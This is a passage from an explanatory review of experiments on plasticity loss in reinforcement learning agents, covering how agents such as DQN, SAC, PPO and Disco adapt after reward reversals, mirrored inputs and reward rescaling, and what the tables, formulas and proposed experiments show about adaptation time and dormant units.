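The same paper changes the objective for a simulated four-legged robot controlled by SAC, rewarding walking for the first 500,000 steps and running for the next 500,000. The researchers chose the settings after 10,000 steps of walking. With those settings the robot learned to walk faster than with the standard ones, but its score dropped at the switch and it then learned almost nothing about running. The settings alone could account for this failure. Testing whether the earlier walking was to blame would require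 a fresh agent trained only to run with the same settings.

### A reversed reward and a mirrored screen

In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) compared reward changes with other changes to a small version of the game Catch. A ball falls down an eight-column grid, and the agent has to place its paddle underneath.

The main agent learned with Disco103, an update rule that was found by automated search and keeps a memory from one update to the next. Luo also ran a version with that memory frozen before the change, and an agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method related to PPO. Halfway through training, Luo either reversed the sign of the reward, mirrored the image the agent sees, or changed nothing. Each condition had 12 runs. All the agents scored nearly perfectly before the change, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

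| Change halfway | A2C, average afterwards | A2C, final | Disco, average afterwards | Disco, final | Frozen Disco, average afterwards | Frozen Disco, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Reward reversed | 0.897 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| Picture mirrored | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.626 | 0.992 | 0.604 | 1.000 |

All three agents ended close to 1 after the reward reversal but took different amounts of time to reach it. Compared with the unchanged game, A2C's average fell by about 0.10 and Disco's by about 0.29. Freezing Disco's memory made little difference.

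The final scores are less impressive than they look because the reversed game is much easier. In the usual version of Catch, the agent earns +1 for catching the ball and −1 for missing it. Luo gives the average return of a random policy as −0.75, which is consistent with catching one ball in eight. Once the reward is reversed, the agent should miss the ball, and random play does so seven times out of eight, so an agent that had forgotten everything it knew about Catch would do quite well.

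Luo scored all three conditions on a common scale. If that scale kept the original reference values, then after the reversal a random policy would score about 0.86 and an agent that still caught every ball would score about −0.14. In that case, Disco's average of 0.709 is below random play. Lack of skill alone can't explain an average that low, so the agent must have still been catching balls for part of the period. Its lost score is roughly what it would lose by catching every ball for a quarter of the remaining training and then missing every ball. For A2C, the equivalent share is under a tenth. Luo didn't report how often the agents caught the ball, which would settle the matter.

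Mirroring the picture nearly reverses the ranking. The reward stays the same, but when the ball is to the right of the paddle, the agent now sees it on the left, so its old policy moves the paddle away from the ball. Disco recovered almost completely, whereas A2C ended at 0.326.

A2C therefore adapted fastest to the reversed reward and worst to the mirrored picture, partly because the mirrored task is harder. Both changes require the agent to reverse its moves, but it can succeed in any of seven columns after the reward reversal and in only one after the mirroring. An agent that always moves away from the ball also never catches one, so it never gets the reward it needs to learn to change. The results give no single measure of an agent's adaptability, because it depends on what changed and on how much of the old skill the new task requires.

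Luo also reversed the controls in a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout. Disco's return was 9.8 before the change and 8.8 at the end, while Disco agents that continued without the change reached 12.3. A2C and PPO ended at about 5.2 and 5.3, slightly above their returns before the change. Disco still had the highest return, but it also lost the most compared with an unchanged run.

### Moved rewards and the effect of old records

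Luo moved the reward in Catch and compared Disco with DQN. The agents trained for 87,000 steps before the change and 87,000 after it. In a separate condition, Luo kept the reward unchanged and swapped the left and right controls.

DQN at first appeared far worse than Disco, but its replay buffer was also much larger. It could hold 100,000 records, more than the 87,000 steps after the change, so it never lost all its records from before the change. Luo therefore added two DQN conditions, one with a buffer of 28,672 records, to match Disco's, and one with the full-size buffer emptied at the moment of the change. The table gives the average score after the change and the average near the end of training, over 18 runs per condition.

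| Agent | Controls reversed, average | Controls reversed, final | Reward moved, average | Reward moved, final | Reward moved, runs that reached 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 0.563 | 0.965 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 18 of 18 |
| DQN, 100,000 records | 0.049 | 0.351 | 0.050 | 0.526 | 0 of 18 |
| DQN, 28,672 records | 0.656 | 0.940 | 0.453 | 0.736 | 11 of 18 |
| DQN, emptied buffer | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.622 | 0.788 | 14 of 18 |

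With the controls reversed, shrinking the buffer raised DQN's average from 0.049 to 0.656, which moved it ahead of Disco, and emptying the buffer raised it to 0.881. The network was unchanged, and with an empty buffer it reached a score of 0.8 after about 9,600 steps on average, so its weights were able to learn the new controls. DQN had adapted poorly before because it was training on old records.

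The results for the moved reward are less clear-cut, and they matter more here because this is the actual reward change. Disco stayed slightly ahead of DQN when their buffers were the same size. DQN had the higher average only when Luo emptied its buffer, and even then it reached 0.8 in fewer runs than Disco and finished lower, at 0.788 against 1.000. In the unchanged game, DQN scored about 0.93. Old records in the buffer explain much of DQN's difficulty with a moved reward, but some of it remained after they were gone. By then the DQN agents were exploring only through one random action in twenty, which may be part of the reason, although Luo didn't test it.

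In Luo's control runs, the same agents continued on an unchanged game. These runs show how much the change hurt performance, but not whether a fresh agent would have done better. Another of Luo's experiments allows a rough comparison with fresh agents, because reversing left and right makes Catch no harder. Newly initialised Disco agents took about 22,000 steps to reach a threshold score in ordinary Catch. Trained Disco agents took about 46,000 steps to reach 0.8 after left and right were reversed. This suggests that earlier training slowed their learning, but Luo didn't design the experiments for this comparison.

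The same substitute would be misleading for DQN. New DQN agents took about 65,000 steps to reach the threshold, while trained agents with an emptied buffer took 9,600 after the reversal. But a new DQN agent starts by acting at random and becomes less random over the first fifth of training, so much of that time reflects its exploration schedule. A fair comparison would give the new agent the same amount of randomness as the trained one.

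Anand and Precup ran a suitable comparison in a 5 by 5 grid with a goal in each corner. The agent starts in the middle, and the rewards for reaching the corners change from time to time. The researchers compared their two-part method with ordinary value learning and with a version that resets its weights at every change, which amounts to a fresh agent. In this experiment the agent always moved at random and learned only to predict returns. This rules out exploration as an explanation for slow learning, but it also leaves the agent with no preferences that could persist. The experiment therefore measures how quickly values change but doesn't show what an agent would go on doing.

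### Why rescaling leaves the best policy alone

Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant c. The average return of any policy π then becomes

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, c \, r_t\right] = c \, J(\pi).$$

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c multiplies every policy's return by c, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If c is −1, the ranking reverses and the worst policy becomes the best, as in the fruit swap. If c is 0, all policies tie.

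Unlike rescaling the reward, adding a constant to it can change the agent's incentives when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. Adding a point at each step gives it a reason to prolong the episode, and subtracting one gives it a reason to finish early.

Rescaling the reward changes the learning problem without changing the objective. Luo found that the size of the reward alone can stop an agent from learning. When Luo multiplied every reward by 1,000 from the start, A2C scored 0.002. With PopArt, a method that automatically rescales the values a network has to predict, it scored 0.996.

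Luo used Disco's memory to test how history from a different reward scale affects an agent. Luo started new agents on rewards multiplied by 0.001 and gave them the memory of another agent. They scored 0.897 when that agent had trained at the same scale and 0.531 when it had trained on rewards a million times larger. The score fell to 0.017 when Luo also restored the unsuitable memory after every update, so that the new agents couldn't revise it. The best policy was the same in every case.

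### Rewards that grow during training

In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) multiply each new reward by a factor that starts at 1 and typically grows by 2% every 100,000 steps, reaching about 1.22 after 1 million steps and 1.81 after 3 million. The agent stores the inflated reward in its replay buffer and doesn't change it afterwards.

The buffer therefore holds rewards on different scales. If the robot does exactly the same thing at step 0 and at step 1 million, the later record has a reward 22% larger. The agent learns more from recent experience, even though it draws records from the buffer at random. So the simple proof about multiplying by a constant strictly applies only when all records share the same factor. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the value estimates may never settle while the rewards keep growing.

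Lee and colleagues tested SAC on eight simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores for each task from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. Inflation of 2% raised the average score from 68.6 to 81.3, while 10% inflation lowered it to 46.6 and shrinking the rewards by 2% lowered it to 36.8. The benefits were smaller and less consistent with TD3, a similar algorithm without SAC's entropy bonus, so part of SAC's gain may come from the shifting balance between the reward and that bonus.

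Lee and colleagues suggest that reward inflation might also preserve plasticity. As an agent improves, its errors shrink, its weight updates get smaller, and more of its units go dormant. Larger rewards keep the updates larger. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, 40.1% of units were dormant at the end of training without inflation, 38.1% with 2% inflation and 32.9% with 10%. With 2% inflation, the share fell from 53.6% to 38.5% on Ant, a four-legged robot, but rose from 44.6% to 49.8% on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

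Agents with fewer dormant units did not reliably perform better. Inflation of 10% generally left the fewest dormant units of any inflation rate but performed worse than no inflation. Lee and colleagues also tried methods that reset parts of the network. These reduced dormant units much further (to 12.4% on HalfCheetah with one method) but did not consistently improve return. They conclude that dormant units alone can't explain why inflation helps.

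In one simple experiment, rescaling the reward led agents to the wrong behaviour even though the right behaviour stayed the same. An agent on a slippery 8 by 8 grid could reach a nearby goal worth 0.25 or a distant one worth 1. It stored its values in a table, so no network was involved. When the rewards stayed constant, 18.8% of runs ended with an agent that reached the small goal more often than the large one. When the rewards grew with 50% inflation, 93.8% did. A longer period of exploration reduced these figures to 0% and 59.4%. Under inflation, the reward for the first goal an agent finds keeps growing, so the agent may stop looking for a better one. Researchers who saw only the final behaviour might think the agent had a different objective.

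### Running forwards, then backwards

Lee and colleagues used HalfCheetah to test whether inflation helps an agent adapt to a new objective. They trained SAC agents for 1 million steps to run forwards, then rewarded them for running backwards. They did eight runs with 2% inflation and eight without.

The inflated agents recovered faster, with a higher average return between 1 million and 1.2 million steps, but later the two groups performed about equally well. Over the whole period after the switch, the inflated agents scored higher (p = 0.044). This is fairly weak evidence from a single comparison with eight runs per group.

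Switching the rewarded direction reverses the reward almost exactly. In the standard version of the task, the reward is the robot's speed in the rewarded direction minus a small penalty for using force. A robot that keeps running forwards after the switch therefore gets a large negative return, while one that stands still gets about zero. As in the fruit swap, the new return alone is enough to distinguish an agent that persists in its old behaviour from one that fits the new reward poorly.

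Lee and colleagues say their results don't establish that having fewer dormant units caused the faster recovery. Their other results give reason to doubt that it did, since 2% inflation reduced the dormant share on HalfCheetah by only two percentage points over 3 million steps. Another possible explanation is that inflation gave newer data more weight. At the switch, new rewards were 22% larger than the oldest ones in the buffer, so the records of running backwards had more influence than they would have had without inflation. A test with an emptied buffer, like Luo's, would help to separate the two explanations.

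The experiment also had no fresh agent trained only to run backwards, so it isn't clear whether a million steps of running forwards slowed or sped up the robots' learning to run backwards. All the agents switched after the same amount of training, so the experiment can't show whether robots that had run forwards for longer would have taken longer to adapt.

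## How adaptation slows with the length of earlier training

To test whether training longer before a reward change slows adaptation to it, an experimenter needs to compare agents that differ only in how long they trained beforehand and measure how long each takes to adapt.

### Measuring adaptation time

*Adaptation time* is the training that an agent needs after the reward change to reach a fixed score on the new reward. Write T(n) for the adaptation time of an agent whose earlier training had length n. A fresh agent is simply the case n = 0, so the ratio

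$$R(n) = \frac{T(n)}{T(0)}$$

shows what the earlier training cost or saved. If R(n) is 3, the trained agent takes three times as long as a fresh one. If it is below 1, the earlier training helped.

Suppose a fresh fruit agent needs 200,000 steps to learn to collect eight more blue fruits than red per episode. An agent that has spent a million steps collecting red might need only 150,000, a ratio of 0.75, because it has already learned to get around the grid. After 20 million steps of collecting red, it might need 600,000, a ratio of 3. These figures are invented, but the ratio could well fall and then rise in a real experiment too, since earlier training first helped and then hurt in the image-classification experiment of Dohare and colleagues.

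The ratio depends on the chosen threshold score. A trained agent may reach a modest score quickly and then stall, so that earlier training seems helpful at one threshold and harmful at a higher one. Some agents never reach the threshold. Their adaptation time is known only to exceed the length of the run, and leaving them out would understate the average. It is safer to also report the share of runs that reached the threshold, as Luo did for the game Catch.

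A rising R(n) is evidence that longer training slows adaptation, but it doesn't show why, and neither does a low score. Even a simple learner with two actions can need as long to unlearn a preference as it spent learning it.

Few experimenters measure adaptation time directly. Most give every agent the same amount of new training and compare the results. If agents that trained longer beforehand do worse, adaptation has slowed, but the comparison doesn't show by how much, because an agent that is behind after a million steps may catch up soon afterwards or never catch up.

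### Three ways to count earlier training

Experimenters can measure earlier training in environment steps, in gradient updates (adjustments to the network's weights) or in the number of earlier changes to the task. Agents that match on one measure can differ on another. After a million steps in the fruit grid, a SAC agent will have made 1 million updates if its *replay ratio*, the number of updates per environment step, is 1, and 32 million if it is 32. Likewise, an agent can spend 20 million steps on one reward or on twenty rewards in succession.

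In most experiments, the numbers of steps, updates and reward changes grow together. If a designer swaps the fruit values every 100,000 steps, the tenth swap comes after ten times as many steps as the first and, at a constant replay ratio, ten times as many updates. If the agent recovers more slowly from the tenth swap than from the first, any of the three could be the cause.

If updates cause the loss of plasticity, a designer can protect an agent by making fewer of them. If the number of reward changes causes it, a single late correction to the reward may be fairly safe, while repeated small corrections may not be.

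### Decline over long training

One way to study the effect of training length is to save copies of a network as it trains and test them all on the same problem. In 2022 work on capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues trained three value-learning agents (DQN, Rainbow and the DQN variant QR-DQN) on five Atari games for 50 million frames, saving the network and its replay buffer every million frames. They then trained each saved copy to reproduce a newly initialised network's outputs on game screens from the copy's own buffer. This fitting phase lasted 50,000 steps according to the main text and 10,000 according to the appendix. Each result averages 50 trials, from five agents and ten sets of random targets. In most games, copies from later in training fitted the targets modestly worse.

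This design comes close to showing how adaptation changes with the length of earlier training, without interference from exploration or old rewards. But steps and updates still rise together, so their effects can't be separated. Lyle and colleagues measured the error left after a fixed amount of fitting, so the size of the delay is unknown.

Fitting random targets is also quite unlike adapting to a new reward. In the fruit swap, the value of any fixed policy under the new reward is the negative of its value under the old one. A network could in principle represent the new values by flipping the signs of the weights in its last layer. It would still have to revise those values as the policy improved, but the first step may be much easier than fitting random targets.

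Lyle and colleagues also tested repeated changes outside reinforcement learning, training networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and replacing the target function 30 times. Small networks fitted each new function less well than the ones before, while networks with around a million weights got better at fitting new functions. Earlier training can therefore help or hurt later learning, depending on how large the network is for its task.

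### Returning to the same games

The decline was much steeper when Abbas and colleagues rotated Rainbow through cycles of five or ten Atari games. The agent learned a game more slowly each time it came back. For comparison, they took the learning curve from a freshly initialised agent's first visit to each game and reused it for every later visit. This estimates how an agent would perform if it were reset at each switch, although they never ran such an agent.

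They also varied the length of the visits. Halving it to 10 million frames meant many more changes within a billion frames, but the decline was less pronounced. With visits of 50 million frames, the agent saw each game only twice and declined about as much as it did with 20 million. This is some evidence that the number of changes alone doesn't determine the damage, but it isn't conclusive, because a short visit also gives a fresh agent less time to pull ahead.

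Abbas and colleagues trained an agent on a rotation of games and measured how far its network's weights moved during the first half of each visit to Alien. By the tenth visit, the weights moved 20% as far as on the first, although the agent's training error had grown and it still had plenty to learn. For an agent that had played the same amount of Alien and no other game, the figure was 75%, and its error was shrinking. The rotating agent had far more total training because it had also played the other games, so its weights may have moved less because of the switches or simply because of the extra training.

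Old data in the replay buffer can't explain much of this slowdown. Buffers in Atari experiments typically hold a million frames, so after the first million of the 20 million frames in each visit to a game, the agent would be learning almost entirely from that game. But the images, rules and reward all changed with each game, so the slowdown can't be attributed to the changed reward alone.

Abbas and colleagues tested a milder change, rotating the agent through different modes of a single game, which mostly altered the rules. A long training history slowed adaptation in Breakout, where performance fell over successive visits, most sharply in modes that gave the agent new ways to control the ball. It sped up adaptation in Freeway, where the agent recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, the agent kept performing well in all modes but one.

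A reward change resembles a change of mode more than a change of game, since the agent keeps seeing the same screens, so the delay may be small. A reward reversal could cause a longer delay, because it penalises actions that were previously good, and none of the mode changes was designed to do that.

### Changing the floor under a walking robot

In Dohare and colleagues' main reinforcement learning experiment (2024), PPO controlled a simulated ant. The friction between the ant's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, so it had to relearn how to walk each time. Over 100 runs, PPO performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse. PPO performed well for longer with a specially tuned version of its optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each weight update, but it still declined after the first two changes.

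PPO discards its data after each batch, so it had no old data to unlearn. The ant was rewarded throughout for moving forwards without too much effort, and only the floor changed. Because the objective stayed the same, an ant that kept its old way of walking would be persisting in a habit that no longer worked, not in an old objective.

The same ant's performance also collapsed when friction stayed constant, so the collapse does not require changes to the task. It is less clear whether such changes speed it up. Dohare and colleagues write that each algorithm performed similarly with constant and changing friction, but Grieco and colleagues, summarising earlier work on PPO, write that changes to the task accelerate its collapse.

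Grieco and colleagues link plasticity loss to the spread of PPO's random actions. If they are right, the number of training steps matters mainly because that spread tends to shrink as training goes on. Two ants trained for the same number of steps could then differ greatly in how well they adapt if their spreads differ.

On-policy algorithms, the family that includes PPO, also lose plasticity on tasks other than the ant. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found plasticity loss throughout their experiments when the data shifted during training, in tasks ranging from gridworlds to the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Several remedies developed for other kinds of agent failed in these experiments, and some did worse than no remedy.

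In a 2023 preprint, Dohare and colleagues trained agents on the changing-friction ant for 100 million steps. The performance of ordinary PPO degraded rapidly, while a version that keeps reinitialising a few little-used units had only a minimal drop over the whole period. Long training therefore does not have to cause the decline if the algorithm keeps renewing part of the network.

### Ten million steps and two hundred million

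A recent set of Atari experiments includes both a short and a very long first phase. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained DQN, QR-DQN and PPO agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps. They then replaced the output layer, because the games have different controls, and continued training on another game. They wanted to compare what the algorithms learn about symmetries in a game, and they stopped at 10 million steps partly to avoid plasticity loss.

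After this short first phase, the effect of earlier training depended heavily on the algorithm and the pair of games. DQN ended with an average return of 5.45 on Breakout if it had trained on Space Invaders first, against 4.15 without earlier training. But the same earlier training halved its return on Pong, from 11.78 to 5.89. PPO did worse with earlier training in five of the six pairings. Each pairing had only three runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

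In a separate test, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents for the full 200 million steps on the first game. After that much training, the effect on the second game was neutral or negative. They suspect many of the agents had lost plasticity, but didn't measure it.

This fits the idea that a longer history slows adaptation, although the evidence is thin. The long condition had one run per pairing, and its starting networks came from an existing public collection rather than from the short condition's training runs. After 200 million steps, an agent may also have learned features too specific to the first game to be of much use in the second. That would remove the benefit of earlier training without making the network harder to train. Again, the images and rules changed along with the reward.

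### Damage in the first steps

Other experiments suggest that agents are most vulnerable at the start of training. Nikishin and colleagues trained SAC agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After 100 environment steps, they paused normal training and updated the networks 100,000 times on the data from those steps. The agents had not recovered after almost a million more steps of normal training.

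The earlier training took very few environment steps, yet the damage lasted for the whole run. The damaged agents differed from normal ones in making a thousand updates for every record they held. The number of updates alone can't have caused the damage, because a normal SAC agent also makes 100,000 updates in its first 100,000 steps without this damage.

No practical system would train this way, but a milder version of the problem appeared at nine updates per step, where the agent performed poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave the data it had collected to a newly initialised agent, the new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore sufficient to learn the task, and the first agent failed because of its network.

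Their remedy was to reinitialise some or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. This raised its score on a set of simulated robot tasks from 501 to 656, averaged over the middle half of runs. The gains grew with the replay ratio and exceeded 100% at 32 updates per step. Since the number of environment steps was the same, this is some of the better evidence that extra updates are themselves harmful. Resets made little difference in cheetah-run, a running task that ordinary SAC already learned reliably.

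Resets work because a new network can relearn quickly from the data stored in the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer periodically, performance suffered badly. But if a designer changes the reward, the new network would learn the old objective from the buffer. The designer would have to either clear the buffer and lose much of the benefit of resetting, or recompute the reward in every stored record.

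Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the timing more closely in their SAC agents, which trained for a million steps on tasks with noisy observations. At intervals they took the network that estimates values, known as the *critic*, and trained it briefly to match its own predictions plus random offsets. They defined plasticity as the share of the initial error that this removed:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

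A value of 1 means the critic fitted the offsets perfectly, and 0 means it made no progress. On the two harder tasks, with the most observation noise and four updates per step, the greatest loss came very early in training.

Some of their agents had a full reset every 200,000 steps. Plasticity fell again after each reset, but by less each time. A newly reset network is as new as one at the start of training, and differs mainly in that it learns from a large buffer that includes records from a better policy. This suggests that the early loss comes from training on few, poor records, since a network's age alone would not explain why later networks lose less.

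### Why a late loss can look harmless

Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the early period of training is critical in agents that learn from images. They switched *data augmentation* on or off partway through training. This technique makes small random changes to the images and keeps the critic more plastic. Agents that began without it did not recover when it was added later, while those that began with it continued to learn well once it was removed.

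Ma and colleagues attribute this to the critic's learning targets, which, as in DQN, include its own estimates of future value. Early in training, these estimates rest on little data and change rapidly, which quickly erodes the critic's plasticity. The critic then can't learn from the better data that arrive later, so Ma and colleagues call this loss catastrophic. They call the gradual loss in a successful agent benign because the agent is already close to the values it needs.

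They then changed the replay ratio during training. One group of agents made 0.5 updates per step throughout and another made 2. A third began at 0.5 and switched to 2 once the critic seemed to have recovered from its early loss of plasticity, judged by the share of its units that were active. The table shows average returns over five runs after 2 million steps.

| Robot task | 0.5 throughout | 2 throughout | 0.5, then 2 |
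|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 828 | 793 | 880 |
| Walker run | 710 | 709 | 758 |
| Quadruped run | 579 | 417 | 784 |

In the quadruped task, the switch came between 0.55 million and 1.2 million steps. The agents that switched therefore made at least twice as many updates as those that stayed at 0.5 updates per step, yet did much better. The agents that made 2 updates per step from the start did worst. The number of updates alone would not explain these results, because it gives an update made early, on poor data, the same weight as one made late.

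Ma and colleagues call the late loss of plasticity benign because their agents had only one task to learn. After a reward change, the agent needs a new policy, and the loss matters. An agent that has slowly lost plasticity while approaching the best policy for red fruit may show no sign of it until the designer swaps the values. Switching off augmentation did not harm agents on the task they were already learning, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether those agents could still learn a different one.

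### A steady decline or a critical period

These results show two patterns. In one, each additional stretch of training makes the next problem somewhat harder. In the other, most of the danger comes early, and agents that get through that period can keep training with little further harm. The patterns are compatible because Ma and colleagues, like Bordne and Biedenkapp, tested whether an agent can finish learning its first task, while Abbas and colleagues tested whether it can learn another task later.

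The experiments also cover different periods. Bordne and Biedenkapp stopped at a million steps. Lyle and colleagues saved their first network after a million frames, when a sudden early loss might already have happened. Abbas and colleagues could first measure learning on a new problem after 20 million frames. The same agent could therefore have both an early collapse and a slow decline, and neither kind of experiment would show both.

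People who retrain agents in practice may also miss the early period because of a selection effect. Designers usually correct the reward of an agent that has already become competent. An agent that suffered a catastrophic early loss probably never became competent, so its designer would have restarted it long before thinking about the reward. For competent agents, the slow decline is likely to be more relevant.

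If so, R(n) for competent agents might start below 1, because useful skills carry over, and then rise as plasticity declines or the old preference becomes harder to change. No one has measured this curve for a changed reward, and none of the experiments above varies the length of training before a change to the reward alone. Steinparz and colleagues came closer with their green and red items, changing only the reward, every 100,000 or every million steps. But the shorter interval also meant more inversions and less time to recover from each.

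An experiment on the fruit grid could settle much of this. The designer would train agents on red fruit for between 100,000 and 100 million steps, swap the values once, and compare each agent's adaptation time with that of a fresh agent that explores just as much. Repeating the experiment at several replay ratios would separate the effect of updates from the effect of steps. Emptying the replay buffer at the swap in half of the runs would show how much of the delay came from old data. Testing how well a copy of each network fits random targets just before the swap would show whether the agents that adapted slowly were the ones that had lost plasticity. The designer could also estimate when plasticity was lost by adding fresh weights at different times and seeing when they start to help.

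To study the effect of the number of swaps, the designer would hold the total number of steps constant and vary how many swaps came before the last one. Each swap would need a new pair of colours. If red and blue alternated, the agent would return on every second swap to an objective it had already learned, and its speed would partly reflect what it remembered. The grid would have to contain all the colours from the start so that the images stayed the same.

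In all of these runs, the designer should also count fruit by colour, to tell persistence from poor fit during the delay.

### Language models with longer pretraining

Language models have a much longer first phase of training than any of these agents. Developers first train them to predict text (*pretraining*), then *fine-tune* them on smaller datasets for particular uses. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less successful, which it calls catastrophic overtraining. The effect appeared in several models of different sizes and designs.

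The accompanying theory implies that the problem is especially severe when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched. It may then be inevitable even with regularisation, which restricts how the weights can change. The study does not determine which features of pretraining, such as the data or the optimiser, make the problem worse.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to a reward that changes while the environment stays the same. If a reversed reward is treated as an extreme mismatch between tasks, the results suggest, only by analogy, that long-trained agents may find reversals harder than small adjustments.

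The underlying problem may also differ. In Abbas and colleagues' agent, the weights barely moved even though the error was large. The overtrained language models seem instead to have become fragile, so that even simple disturbances to their weights do more damage. Both would adapt poorly, but methods that make weights easier to move might help the agent and harm the language models.

The question of a changed reward also arises when developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. Halvagal and colleagues worry that fine-tuning with methods like PPO could shift what a language model has learned towards which action to take, at the expense of more general structure that helps it with new tasks. They base this on PPO's poor transfer between Atari games. In their language-model experiment, they only prompted an existing model to navigate a maze and did not train it further.

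## Why a trained network may fail to fit a new reward

Some of the delay after a reward change would occur even in an agent that stores its values in a table.

### The cost of old values in a table

Suppose the fruit agent stores a single number, Q, for eating a red fruit, and ignores whatever comes later. Each time it eats one, it moves Q part of the way towards the reward r:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q),$$

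where α is the step size. Every update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. After long training on the old reward, Q is +1. The designer then swaps the values, so r becomes −1 and the error is 2. A fresh table starts with Q at 0, so its error is 1. The trained table therefore needs

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

extra updates to catch up, which is about 6.6 when α is 0.1. To get within 0.05 of the new value, the fresh table needs 29 updates and the trained one needs 36.

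Once Q has settled, the number of extra updates does not depend on how long the agent trained before the swap. Q comes within 0.01 of +1 after 44 updates, and an agent that has eaten a million red fruits still has only that +1 to unlearn. In a full grid, the values of later fruit increase the number of extra updates, but that number is still bounded. A delay that keeps growing with prior training must therefore have another cause.

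The calculation also gives the length of persistence. Suppose the table has a second entry for blue fruit, which must rise from −1 to +1, and that both entries receive equal numbers of updates. The agent goes on preferring red until the two entries meet at 0, which takes the same 6.6 updates. (An agent that prefers red will seldom eat blue, so in practice the second entry may change much more slowly.)

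A different update rule can make the delay grow with past training, even without a network. If the learner averages every reward it has ever received, then after n rewards of +1 it needs n rewards of −1 to bring the average down to 0. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, prove a similar result for agents that learn from a replay buffer that never discards data. When there are no later rewards to estimate, the gradient at the start of the k-th round of training comes only from the newest data and is scaled by 1/k, so new data has less initial effect the longer the agent has trained.

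The proof assumes a buffer that grows forever. In DQN, the share of new data stops shrinking once the buffer is full, and PPO keeps no old data. If adaptation keeps slowing in these agents, the most likely causes are the policy's decreasing randomness and the network itself.

### From a table to a network

Each entry in a table changes independently, but a network's predictions share weights, so an update for one state moves the predictions for others. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, use a formula that captures the difference. Let e be the list of errors on a set of inputs. For a small step of gradient descent, the drop in squared error is roughly proportional to

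$$e^\top K e,$$

where K is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. Its entry for two inputs is the dot product of their gradients, so it records how far an update for one input also moves the prediction for the other.

For a table, K is the identity matrix, so all errors shrink at the same rate, but for a network some patterns of error shrink much faster than others. Each step multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ in K by about 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so the error barely shrinks when λ is tiny and doesn't shrink at all when λ is 0. Designers choose a network's initial weights so that K is well behaved, but after long training on the old reward, K may not suit a new one.

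Lyle and colleagues compared K in a new network and in three networks that had lost plasticity. One of the three had learned targets with a large average, and the other two had memorised a series of random labels using different kinds of unit. In all three, K had degenerated so that much of it was close to a low-rank matrix, and updates for different inputs therefore interfered with one another. Several unrelated causes can thus produce the same slow learning.

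### Familiar states with new values

*PLASTIC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) divides plasticity into *input plasticity*, the ability to adapt when the inputs change, and *label plasticity*, the ability to adapt when the right answer for a given input changes. Its example of a change that requires label plasticity is a good action becoming bad, as happens when a reward is reversed.

Just after the fruit swap, the agent sees the same grids as before and only their values have changed, so a reward change mainly tests label plasticity. Input plasticity matters later, when the agent's new behaviour takes it to unfamiliar states. If the designer moves a goal to a distant part of the environment, input plasticity may matter almost immediately.

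Lee and colleagues tested input plasticity and label plasticity separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For input plasticity, they fed the photographs to a network in 100 successive portions. For label plasticity, they reassigned the class labels 100 times, so every cat picture might move from class 3 to class 4. The network made 500 updates after each change.

Layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside each layer, and an optimiser that seeks smooth regions of the loss mostly helped networks adapt to new inputs. Resetting the last few layers, or using units that pass on both positive and negative signals, mostly helped them adapt to new labels. A remedy that helps an agent adapt to new surroundings may therefore do little for one whose reward has changed.

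Not everyone agrees that changed labels are a problem of plasticity. Klein and colleagues describe an argument by Elsayed and Mahmood that adjusting to new labels should in theory require changing only the output layer. The argument fits the reassigned photographs, where rearranging the output weights would have solved the task each time, and the fruit swap, where the output weights would mostly need to change sign. But resetting the last layers helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that gradient descent does not reliably find this solution.

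### Dormant units

Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU units. Such a unit computes z = w·x + b from its inputs x and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient for its incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \delta\, x & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where δ is the error signal from the layers above. A unit whose z is negative for every input receives no gradient. Its weights then stay where they are, and it stays silent unless its inputs change.

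Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual measure. A unit's score is its average activation divided by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|},$$

where h is a unit's output and H is the number of units in the layer. If four units have average activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, these are also their scores, because the layer's average is 1. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold, which in the strictest case is 0.

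The score misses some units that can't learn. A tanh unit, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, saturates when its input is large. With an input of 5, its output is 0.9999 and its slope is about 0.0002, so it passes on almost no gradient although it looks highly active.
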